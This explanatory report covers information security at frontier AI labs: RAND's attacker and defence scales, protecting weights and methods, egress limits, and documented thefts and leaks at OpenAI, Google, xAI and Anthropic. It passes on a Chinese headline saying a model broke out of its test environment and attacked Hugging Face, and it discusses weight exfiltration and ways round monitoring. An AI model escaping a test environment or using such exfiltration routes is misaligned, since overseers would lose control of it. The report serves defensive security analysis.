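# Information security at frontier AI labs: convenience, talk and the protection of methods

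## What do frontier labs have to protect, and from whom?

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Like other technology companies, these labs hold customer records, source code and business plans. They also hold two kinds of secret specific to their field: the files that make up a trained model, and the methods their staff use to build such models. Information security at a frontier lab is largely about keeping both from people who have no right to them. The labs have an obvious commercial interest in doing so. The public has an interest too, because a thief would run a stolen model without the restrictions and monitoring that its developer applies, and some models may be capable enough for that to matter to national security.

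Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from RAND, a US nonprofit research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes how a lab could guard its model files and against what sort of attacker. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also written for RAND, extends the scheme to methods.

### Weights and methods

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. When a language model answers a question, a computer does a very long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

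RAND started with weights because they embody nearly all of what a lab has spent on computing, data and research. In 2024 it cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs but still has to pay to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) at the time. The thief also has to know the model's architecture, meaning how its layers fit together, though the structure of the stolen file may reveal it.

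An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of know-how that improves AI systems, whether by making them more capable, cheaper to run or easier to deploy. "Method" will serve as the everyday word for it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count both the bare idea and the working implementation. They leave out the weights themselves, raw datasets, and general knowledge that any textbook contains. They then sort methods by the stage of a model's life at which engineers apply them:

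- Training methods shape the base model. One example is a finding about budgets: with a fixed amount of computing, a lab may do better to train a smaller model on more text than a larger model on less.
- Post-training methods change a model after that first, expensive stage. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred.
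- Inference methods improve the running of the finished model. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them, so that text comes out sooner.

All three examples have been in the open literature for years. The methods a lab would most like to keep secret are not available as illustrations.

### Four properties that decide how well a method keeps

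Some methods leak much more easily than others, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues trace the differences to four security properties: size, access, medium and observability.

Size covers both length and complexity. A new prompt format or tuning trick may fit into a few sentences that one person can memorise. A complete training pipeline can contain tens of thousands of lines of code, which is too much for anyone to memorise.

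Access depends on how many people need the method to do their jobs. A small research team can keep some methods to itself, but many are useless until the engineers who train the model or serve it to customers can apply them. An outsider can approach any of these people or attack their laptops.

The medium is the form in which a method is stored, such as a design document, a code repository, a slide deck for the company's leadership or somebody's memory. A method is often stored in several of these at once. If a training recipe exists as code, as an internal write-up and in its developers' memories, someone could steal the code, steal the document or draw the recipe out of a developer with a well-placed question over dinner. Securing any one of the three does not protect the other two.

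Observability is how much outsiders can work out from the product alone. When the first reasoning models were released, customers and competitors could see that a model could work through a problem at length before answering. A subtle change to the training process, by contrast, may leave no visible trace in the product.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong relation between a method's value and its size. Experts at their workshop said the central mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, is compact enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The example is hypothetical, because Google's researchers published the transformer openly in 2017, and someone who overheard the idea would still have had to build a working system. Even so, it shows that labs can't rely on guarding a few large, obvious assets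 to protect everything important.

Weights are much easier to protect. They are enormous and exist only as digital files. Most people who use them never need to read the whole file, because a researcher can send inputs to a model and receive outputs through a narrow interface while the weights stay on a server. RAND gave this as one of its reasons for tackling weights first in 2024. A model's architecture, by contrast, is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer", and more people need to know it.

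### How long each takes to copy

A model with one trillion parameters (treated here as one trillion weights), stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it over a connection that carries 100 megabits a second takes 80,000 seconds (8 trillion divided by 100 million), or about 22 hours. At 1 megabit a second, it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

A 300-word description of a method takes up about 2 kilobytes, or 16,000 bits, so the model file is 500 million times larger. The slower of the two connections can send the description in under a fiftieth of a second. A person can also say it aloud in two minutes.

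One trillion is a reasonable round number, though current models can be larger. The model card for *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a copy would take about two and a half days on the faster line and more than eight months on the slower one. A thief may also need to copy less. Models often still work decently when each parameter takes up only 4 bits, which halves the times for a model stored at one byte per parameter. RAND also warns that part of a model, perhaps a quarter of it, might already give a thief dangerous capabilities, and advises assuming that the effective size is at least ten times smaller than the file. Even a tenth of the file is 50 million times the size of the description.

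Files this large are slow to steal if the defender sets an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. RAND suggests letting approved researchers run any code they like on a server that holds the weights, but allowing only 400 kilobytes of results out per hour. At that rate, the one-terabyte file would take about 285 years to copy out. For labs facing stronger attackers, RAND proposes a hardware limit across every connection, for instance through low-bandwidth cables, so that no more than about 5 per cent of the weights' size can leave in a year.

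At least one lab has taken up the idea. In *activating asl3 protections* (May 2025), Anthropic said it had more than 100 security controls for protecting weights, including "preliminary" egress limits. Security systems can use unusual traffic to detect a theft and block it partway through. Anthropic expected to tighten the limits over time until a thief could hardly finish before being caught.

It is less clear how far a lab can tighten upload limits. A company that sells access to a model has to send text to its customers, so the cap cannot be lower than that traffic. In his 2024 post *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Ryan Greenblatt considers whether a lab could set a cap low enough to stop even an attacker with complete control of its servers from getting the weights out. He notes that a looser cap would still force the attacker to take over a substantial share of the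 upload capacity. Compressing the text may allow a lower cap. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its answers succinctly and then encoded the result, reducing the text to about 3 per cent of its original size. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about upload limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap in practice, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous to legitimate work.

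The dispute hardly matters for methods, because an egress limit does almost nothing to protect them. Under the very strict cap of 400 kilobytes an hour, the 300-word description gets out in 18 seconds. Even the largest methods are protected only a little by their size. A pipeline of 50,000 lines of code, at 40 characters a line, is 2 megabytes, which would take five hours under that cap and 16 seconds at 1 megabit a second. A limit low enough to stop a page of text would also stop staff from sending email, and they could still pass on a method in conversation.

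A lab that wants to protect a method has to control who learns it. Compartmentalisation means dividing information so that each person can reach only the part their work needs. Least privilege is a related rule for computer systems that gives each account only the access its task requires. Neither stops people from passing on what they do know, so a lab that uses both still faces insider threat, the risk that someone with legitimate access steals or leaks information, or is pressed into helping an outsider.

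### Who might come for them

RAND grades attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5. It introduced the scale in the 2024 report on weights, and the 2026 report on methods reproduces it unchanged. The figures are rough ceilings for a single operation.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
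| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal hacker groups, industrial spies, insiders |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | State-sponsored groups, foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

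The scale describes operations rather than organisations. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and that they reserve OC5 for the few they care about most. A lab worried about a particular country therefore has to consider how badly that country wants what the lab has. The levels also differ in more than money and headcount. From OC4 upwards, attackers can draw on a state's other powers, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications, and their teams include people who recruit human sources or break into buildings.

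RAND rates defences on a matching scale of security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at each level should stop attackers of the same number, so an SL3 system can probably stop an OC3 operation. Each level also includes the requirements of the levels below it. RAND is less confident about SL5 than about the lower levels. It defines SL1 to SL4 by what a system can "likely" thwart, but SL5 requires only a plausible claim that the system would stop most OC5 operations. In 2024, RAND judged that no lab could yet reach SL5.

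All of this rests on expert judgement, mainly interviews with 32 specialists in security and AI, rather than measured success rates. The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some believed that the SL3 measures would hold against anybody, while others believed that no system would seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the defence scale to methods with insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which add measures to those that protect the weights. A lab can choose different levels for the two. It might protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

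An insider such as a disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a ten-person criminal team. RAND places both at OC3 only because defending against either takes a comparable investment. As a result, a lab can meet SL2 in full, with sound passwords, encrypted disks and prompt software updates, and still have made no provision for betrayal by its own staff, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

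The risk is greater still for methods, because an employee who understands a technique already has it and doesn't need to get a file past anyone. The attacker's budget also matters less. Experts who rated routes to a lab's methods for Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged several feasible even at OC1, including going through former employees and tricking current ones, because these routes depend mainly on lapses by the defender.

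## Which thefts and leaks are on the public record?

Court files and press reports describe at least four cases since 2022 in which someone deliberately took, or allegedly took, secrets from a frontier lab or its parent company. The suspect was an employee in three of them. The evidence is uneven. A jury has convicted the Google engineer Linwei Ding, but an engineer accused of bugging OpenAI has not yet stood trial. The claims against a former engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, come from a civil suit, and the public account of a 2023 break-in at OpenAI comes from anonymous sources. Anthropic also accidentally exposed internal material twice in March 2026.

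| Case | What left the company | Route | How it came to light | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI recorder, 2026 (alleged) | Recordings of meetings, copies and photographs of files | Hidden recorder, Dropbox, photography | Staff found the recorder | No camera in the room; cameras elsewhere and stored logs pointed to a suspect |
| Google, 2022–23 (jury verdict) | Files on AI chips and data centres | Text pasted into notes, then uploaded to a personal account | A later upload and a talk in Beijing led Google to search his records | Monitoring missed the copying; stored logs revealed it |
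| OpenAI forum, 2023 (press report) | Staff discussions of AI designs | Break-in to internal messaging | Anonymous sources told a newspaper | The intruder did not reach the systems that held the models |
| xAI, 2025 (civil claim) | Confidential technical files | Transfer from a work laptop to personal storage | Review of security logs | Software logged the copying but did not stop it |
| Anthropic draft post, 2026 (accident) | Unpublished files, including a draft on a new model | Files left public by default | Outsiders found them | Nobody had changed the default setting |
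| Claude Code, 2026 (accident) | Source code of a coding product | Debugging file in a public release | An outsider noticed it | Release checks missed the file |

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. On October 9, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had worked at the company as an engineer since July 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the criminal complaint. He faces one count under the federal Wiretap Act of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. The charge carries up to five years in prison and doesn't require proof that he obtained a trade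 secret. The evidence has not yet been tested at trial.

*FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) draws on an FBI agent's affidavit to describe the preparations. The agent wrote that about six weeks before the recorder was built, Alfozan asked an AI assistant that OpenAI provides for its staff which meeting rooms held six or more people, which hosted high-level meetings, and where external partners usually met. The room where staff later found the recorder hosted leadership meetings and briefings for government officials and business partners. According to the complaint, those meetings often covered proprietary research, product plans and technical progress that OpenAI had not made public. Only executives and their assistants could reserve the room, and Alfozan had no authority to use it.

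Between September 24 and 30, someone used a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife to get help building a recorder. Prosecutors attribute the prompts to Alfozan, and the complaint does not charge his wife. The prompts asked for continuous recording, live listening, an encrypted memory card and a USB connection that would draw power without exchanging data. Later prompts asked for recording triggered by speech, and for a second and third unit. The recorder was a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone and a memory-card slot, made by a company in Shenzhen. If the allegations are right, an engineer with a chatbot and a small off-the-shelf board could bug one of the most sensitive rooms at a frontier lab. The weakest attacker on RAND's scale could have obtained the same equipment, but would have had no reason to be in the building.

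OpenAI had no camera in the room when the recorder was installed, so investigators used cameras elsewhere in the offices. Those cameras showed Alfozan near the room on ten days in September by Gioino's count, and on half a dozen occasions according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). On September 28, the day prosecutors think he installed the recorder, he was there from early afternoon until 6:30 p.m. OpenAI said it had used its own models to study the device and trace it to him. The company then put a camera in the room, which filmed him on October 5 entering and checking behind the television. Staff had found the recorder five days earlier, although some later news reports describe this footage as showing him planting it. Also on October 5, security staff searched a bag he had left in a printer room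 and found a second board of the same make.

The cameras and logs helped to identify a suspect, but they did not keep him out. The rule on who could reserve the room covered bookings, and an employee could evidently still walk in. The assistant's answers are less clearly a failure, because one of its functions is to help staff find rooms. OpenAI had not replied to Fortune's question about whether the questions to the assistant had raised an alert before anyone found the recorder. An egress limit would not have helped either, since a recorder that stores sound on a memory card sends nothing over the company's network.

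#### What he may have taken

In October, investigators could not say whether the recorder had captured anything. OpenAI copied the memory card, but nobody managed to recover or decrypt any files. By late November, prosecutors said that Alfozan's own computer held hundreds of audio files, dozens of which had captured discussions at OpenAI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. They said many of the recordings involve discussions of "what may be trade secrets". The recordings date from throughout September, so some must predate the installation on September 28 and come from an earlier placement or another device.

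Prosecutors also said that he had AI-generated transcripts of some recordings, sorted by date and content, and that at least one recording was of a meeting with representatives of a foreign government (Focal News, *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ*, 2026). Transcripts would make a month of meetings quick to search. Prosecutors further allege that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, November 24, 2026).

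At the time of the arrest, OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That could be accurate even if every later allegation is true, since a recorded discussion of a research result doesn't fall into any of those categories. Such a recording may be the most useful form in which a method can leave a lab, because the people in the room have already picked out what matters and explained it to each other.

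#### The alleged Saudi connection

The case for a link to the Saudi state comes mainly from a detention memo in which prosecutors argued that Alfozan would flee. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) describes the memo. Prosecutors said that throughout 2025 and 2026 Alfozan exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who told him about a new AI initiative in the kingdom and wanted him to join it. When his contact asked when he planned to leave OpenAI, Alfozan replied that he would wait until his stock had vested. Investigators also found a note headed "Riyadh tasks", which included finding an apartment and a job for his wife. He held a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for October 12, at the start of his parental leave. The memo alleges that a Saudi military official booked and paid for his family's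 flight after the arrest.

Taken alone, most of this would also fit an engineer who was being recruited by a foreign employer and planned to move home. The alleged recordings make it look like more than that, but the messages prosecutors have described publicly do not show him offering to hand the recordings over. In a November motion for release, his lawyer wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that his client was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the motion wrongly assumed their investigation was complete.

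In October, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse found a "significant" risk that Alfozan would not appear in court and ordered him held without bail, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). On November 24, Tse allowed his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. Alfozan is to pay half of the bond and three long-standing friends guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reported that the judge cited insufficient evidence that Alfozan had spied for the Saudi government.

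The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reported on December 3 that a hearing on the request was due that day. Jury selection is due to begin on January 20, 2027.

### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding's case has gone much further. Ding was a Google software engineer who worked on the infrastructure for training and running large AI models. The US Department of Justice announced his arrest in March 2024, accusing him of stealing more than 500 confidential files while secretly working for two companies based in China. The files covered the design of Google's AI chips and the software that lets thousands of them work together as one supercomputer. In RAND's terms, he was accused of taking know-how about building and running models, not weights.

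Prosecutors said that he copied text from Google's internal files into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those to a personal Google Cloud account. Google monitored transfers out of its network, but copying the text into Notes first helped him avoid immediate detection. Most of the copying took place between May 2022 and May 2023. During that time, one Chinese company offered him a post as chief technology officer, and he founded another.

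Google did not notice any of the uploads until December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account while he was in China. He told a company investigator that he wanted the files as a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted them. Later that month Google learned that he had presented himself as the head of a Chinese start-up at an investor conference in Beijing. It cut off his access and searched his network activity history, which revealed the earlier uploads. Security footage showed that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the door of a US office so that he appeared to be at work there.

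Google had kept the evidence for months before anyone had a reason to look at it. The badge system also had not shown who was in the building, because a badge reader checks the badge, not who is holding it.

In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The maximum sentence is 15 years for each espionage count and 10 for each theft count. At trial, his lawyer argued that the documents could not be trade secrets because Google had left them open to thousands of employees. The jury was not persuaded, but US law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A lab that lets most of its staff read a document therefore makes it easier for a thief's lawyer to argue that the document was never a secret.

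### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

The other case at OpenAI involved an outsider. Cade Metz reported in the New York Times in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. Metz's two anonymous sources said the hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models.

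OpenAI's executives told staff and the board about the break-in in April 2023. They did not tell the public, reasoning that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not inform the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The incident intensified a dispute inside the company about whether its security was good enough. It is not publicly known how the hacker got in or how OpenAI found out.

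The intruder seems not to have got from the messaging system into the model systems, so the weights were probably safe, but the lab's methods were exposed. Engineers use an internal forum to explain to each other, in ordinary language, what works and what doesn't, and they rarely think of it as containing secrets. An intruder who can read it learns the reasoning behind the code without having to steal any code.

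### xAI and the engineer who was leaving

In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had resigned the month before to take a job at OpenAI. xAI alleged that on July 25, three days before resigning, he had copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal storage system. By then he had sold about $7 million of xAI stock. xAI also said that he had renamed and compressed files and deleted logs to hide the copying, and had admitted taking files when it confronted him. These are a plaintiff's claims, and xAI had an interest in making the files sound valuable when it told the court that they could save a competitor billions of dollars in research.

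xAI said it discovered the copying on August 11, during a routine review of records from its security software. The control therefore worked in the sense that it left a trail, but the review came 17 days after the transfer and two weeks after the resignation. Copying by staff who are about to leave is a well-known pattern in trade-secret cases. A lab that reviews its logs every few weeks will usually find out once the person has gone.

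Early in September 2025, a federal judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI as a precaution, without deciding whether he had broken the law. xAI then sued OpenAI, alleging that it had recruited xAI's staff to get its secrets. In February 2026 the same judge dismissed that complaint, with permission to amend it, because xAI had described what its former employees did without alleging enough misconduct by OpenAI. Such claims are generally difficult because a lab may be able to prove from its own logs that an engineer copied a file, but it can't see inside the engineer's new company and may never learn whether anyone there used the file.

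### Accidental exposure

Labs also publish secrets by mistake. In late March 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a publicly searchable store connected to its website. They included a draft blog post about Claude Mythos, a model the company had not yet announced. Anthropic's publishing system made uploaded files public unless somebody changed the setting, and the company attributed the exposure to human error. It closed the store after Fortune contacted the company. The draft revealed the model's existence and Anthropic's view of its abilities, including the risks it posed to cybersecurity, but did not explain how to build it.

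Within a week Anthropic made a second mistake, which exposed the source code of Claude Code, a program that lets its models write and edit software on a user's computer. Anthropic distributes the program in a compressed form that people can run but not easily read. On March 31, a new release included a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed program back to the original code. Outsiders could use it to recover about half a million lines of source code. One of them posted about it online, and copies spread before Anthropic could withdraw the release. The company again blamed human error, this time in packaging, and said that no customer data or credentials had leaked.

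The Claude Code source contained no model weights, but it showed in detail how Anthropic gives a model instructions and tools and keeps it on course through a long task. RAND's scheme would class this know-how about getting more out of a finished model as a method. The attacker scale does not apply here, because there was no attacker. Both incidents lacked a check on what was about to become public, which would cost little compared with almost anything RAND recommends against a capable intruder. Withdrawing the release could not undo the disclosure, because thousands of strangers had already downloaded the file.

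Similar mistakes are common in the industry. In November 2025 the cloud-security company Wiz reported that 65 per cent of the firms on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies, had leaked secrets on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The secrets were credentials such as passwords, access tokens and keys to online services, and Wiz counted only those it had verified. Besides the companies' current public code, its researchers searched deleted copies, old versions, automated logs and the personal accounts of people who worked there.

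Wiz found leaked keys lying in public for 65 per cent of the companies, but did not report that anyone had used them. The keys varied in importance. One of the worst, a token for the model-sharing site Hugging Face, would have opened about 1,000 private models at a company that Wiz did not name. Most companies on the list are start-ups that build products on AI rather than frontier labs, so the percentage can't be assumed to apply to labs such as OpenAI or Google. A small slip can still lead to a serious theft, because whoever finds a leaked key can log in as a legitimate user. When Wiz tried to warn the companies, almost half of its messages failed to reach anyone or got no answer.

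### What the record leaves out

A theft reaches the public record only if someone notices it and someone discloses it. Suppose, for illustration, that labs notice half of all thefts and that one in five of those becomes public. Four known cases would then imply about 40 thefts, compared with about four if labs noticed and disclosed nearly everything. Nobody outside the labs knows which assumption is closer to the truth, and the labs know only about the thefts they have noticed.

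A theft or leak becomes public only if someone detects it and someone discloses it, and the known cases show delays at both steps. Ding copied files for about a year before Google noticed, and the search began after he made a further upload and a public appearance. OpenAI knew about the 2023 intrusion and kept it private for more than a year, until sources told a newspaper. A company has little incentive to announce that a rival or a foreign government may hold its research, and it may not have to if no customer data was taken.

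The filters also distort the record of how secrets leave. Investigators can find a file transfer because it creates a log entry, and they can find a hidden recorder because it is a physical object. An engineer who explains a technique to a friend or a new colleague leaves neither kind of evidence. None of the four deliberate cases consists of talk alone, although the experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even a weak attacker could get methods out of current and former employees. Distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a lab's model, is missing because it copies some of the model's ability without taking any file.

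The public record probably under-represents capable attackers too. None of the four cases involves a publicly identified state hacking operation, but the best-resourced states are also the most able to avoid detection. The absence of stolen weights is a little more reassuring, because files that large are slow to copy out. That reassurance holds only where a lab watches its outgoing traffic closely and would disclose a theft it found, and there is hardly any such reassurance about methods.

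## Why do convenience and speed leave gaps?

Most of the suspects in the known cases already had the access they needed. Google had given Linwei Ding access to the files he copied, and xAI had given Xuechen Li the work laptop from which he allegedly took company files. Labs hand out access freely because it lets engineers work faster. AI research is largely trial and error, and a researcher who waits a day for permission to read a colleague's code may lose a day of experiments. But an intruder who takes over the researcher's account gets the same access, as does a researcher who decides to steal.

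### Everyday conveniences and what they expose

Many software companies keep most of their code in a single repository, called a monorepo. An engineer can search all of it at once, reuse a colleague's work, and update a shared component and every program that depends on it in one change. With separate repositories, the engineer might have to make several requests for access to do the same thing.

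The drawback of a monorepo is that one account can read a great deal. GitHub grants read access to whole repositories, as Plumb (2026) explains in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, so an administrator can't let an engineer read one directory but not the next. GitHub can require a second person to approve a change before it takes effect, but that only protects the code from tampering and doesn't stop someone from reading it to learn a lab's methods.

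Other systems allow finer control. *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* (2016), by Rachel Potvin and Josh Levenberg of Google, describes the company's monorepo. Administrators could restrict individual files, such as those containing business-critical algorithms, but most of the code was open to everyone who used the system.

In July 2026, researchers at Hacktron, a security start-up, showed how much access one account can give an attacker. Within 72 hours of finding the first flaw, they took over the account of an OpenAI employee who had connected a coding agent, an AI program that reads and edits code for its user, to the company's monorepo. According to Plumb, they proposed one harmless change, stopped before reading any source code, and told OpenAI. They also noted that people can connect email and Slack, a workplace chat service, to the same kind of account,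 so a real attacker might have gone further, though they did not test this.

Chat channels and shared documents also save time. A researcher who posts a puzzling result may get an answer within minutes, and a newcomer can read back through months of discussion to learn why the team dropped an approach. An outsider who gets in can read the same archive. Even the failed experiments in it are valuable, because a competitor can avoid repeating them. The hacker who broke into OpenAI's messaging systems in 2023 took design details from staff discussions, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

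Internal AI assistants make all this material easier to search, because an engineer can ask a question in ordinary language without knowing which document holds the answer. An assistant that works with its user's permissions gives nobody new access rights, but it removes the work of searching that used to protect badly organised information. Suppose an employee can open 20,000 documents and needs two minutes to skim each one. Skimming them all would take 667 hours, or about 17 working weeks, while an assistant might find the relevant ones in minutes.

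The Alfozan case suggests how an insider could use such a tool. According to a court filing, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI asked the staff assistant for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and for the OpenAI officials most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. Without the assistant, an employee would have had to ask around or read many calendars and memos to find this out. But an assistant can also record every question, so a lab could look for ones unrelated to the person's job.

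Laptops let engineers work anywhere, so someone at home can restart a failed training run at midnight or install a free software package without asking anyone. But the laptop may also carry copies of files out of the building every evening, and its monitoring software can't detect a phone photographing the screen. The free packages are also a risk. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports that attackers have compromised software libraries used by leading labs, and that researchers depend on insecure open-source software to work as fast as they do.

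Labs grant permissions for a task and then forget to withdraw them. Administrators have a reason to grant a permission promptly because someone is waiting for it, but nobody is waiting for them to remove it, and removal might break a program that still depends on it. Leaving it in place also saves the engineer from asking again. Suppose each of 1,000 engineers receives one new permission a month. If no permissions expire and nobody leaves, the lab has 36,000 active permissions after three years. If each expires after 90 days, it has about 3,000. An intruder who takes over a long-serving engineer's account gains every permission that person has accumulated.

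Coding agents can inherit it too. Erik Avakian, a former chief information security officer for the state of Pennsylvania, told Plumb that companies should give each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials, and check what it can actually reach.

### What OpenAI's staff told reporters

Two investigations from autumn 2026 describe how OpenAI weighed these risks against speed. Reuters published the first in early November, drawing on five unnamed people familiar with the lab's practices. AsiaOne republished it as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

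The five said that some employees had raised concerns with top leaders and the board even before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. They argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information fairly easily. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

The five sources' main complaint to Reuters was that OpenAI had stored most of its code in the monorepo, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's complexity may once have deterred some attackers, but AI agents can now sift through it. The sources also said OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Three of them told Reuters that researchers' changes to internal tools for testing AI systems did not always go through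 regular security reviews, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026).

OpenAI disputed the overall account. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in defence against insiders, criminals and states. OpenAI said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither model weights nor critical details of its models. It said it now reviews its internal tools periodically. One of the five sources agreed that the company has restricted access to sensitive work, and two sources said it had begun to strengthen its defences. OpenAI announced a further round of internal security testing on November 2.

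Much of this disagreement may be about timing, because the sources described past practice and OpenAI described the present. Some of it depends on the meaning of "critical", because a repository with no weights and no complete model design could still contain data-processing code or testing tools that would save a rival months of work. Reuters's sources are also a selected group, since employees who were satisfied with security had less reason to talk to a reporter. Nothing they said shows that the open access led to a theft.

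The New York Times had published the other investigation on September 29. Its reporters had seen emails in which two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, either to gauge their abilities or to secure them. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The two employees said no extra security measures followed, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

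The emails record executives choosing a release date over a security request. They are better evidence than recollections, although the public has not seen them in full. They concern monitoring models rather than the theft of methods, so they do not confirm the complaints about the monorepo.

凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the same article, includes complaints from outside OpenAI. Hacktron's researchers said OpenAI at first questioned their method. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, criticised how far they had gone, then apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Mohan Pedhapati of Hacktron said OpenAI still relied on other firms' software for critical infrastructure, as a start-up would, and asked why it used Slack for such important work. He said the flaw could have given him full access to OpenAI's Slack messages. A lab that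 rents a chat service doesn't have to build one, but it does have to defend every connection between that service and its own accounts.

OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Times that the company takes every security report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns, and acts immediately on flaws that outside researchers find. He also acknowledged that it needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some AI development. The timing of the Hacktron fix partly supports his claim that OpenAI acts immediately. According to Plumb, the company confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the initial report, whatever its first reaction was.

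### Earlier accounts from inside the labs

Both investigations concern OpenAI alone. For other labs, the main source is Gladstone AI, a company that studies AI and national security. Its researchers spoke to staff and whistleblowers at frontier labs from 2022 to early 2024, and in 2024 they published what they had heard. The company's 2025 report, by Harris and Harris, repeats the main claims. Insiders said that state-backed attackers were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, and that executives at some top labs had shut down their researchers' calls for better security. One researcher described a running joke that their lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on all its work.

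Gladstone did not name the people or, in most cases, the labs, so outsiders can't check these accounts. The claim that weights were regularly stolen is especially hard to assess because no such theft has reached the public record. Labs might have hidden the thefts, or the insiders might have been repeating rumours. The joke is evidence of what staff believed, but they may have had no direct knowledge of any theft.

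For their 2025 report on how the US government might support a secure superintelligence project, Harris and Harris spent 12 months interviewing more than 100 specialists. These included lab researchers and executives, former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, data-centre builders and lawyers, so not necessarily all of them had seen lab practice first-hand. Several researchers said that security at the labs had improved somewhat over the previous year but was still far too weak to stop an attack by a state. Harris and Harris redacted parts of the report.

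The most specific account came from a former OpenAI researcher, who said he knew of two serious flaws. One could give users access to the weights of the lab's most valuable model. The other, by his assessment, would have let any employee copy weights off the servers undetected. Testers had found the second flaw and recorded it in internal documents and Slack channels. He said security staff and managers knew about both flaws, but nobody dealt with them for months, and he did not know whether anyone ever had. If he was right, an intruder who could read those channels would have found instructions for copying the weights undetected.

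### Why people work around controls

A lab can add rules to address these problems, but it then depends on busy people to follow them. Researchers in usable security, who study how people deal with security systems, have examined why people often do not follow such rules.

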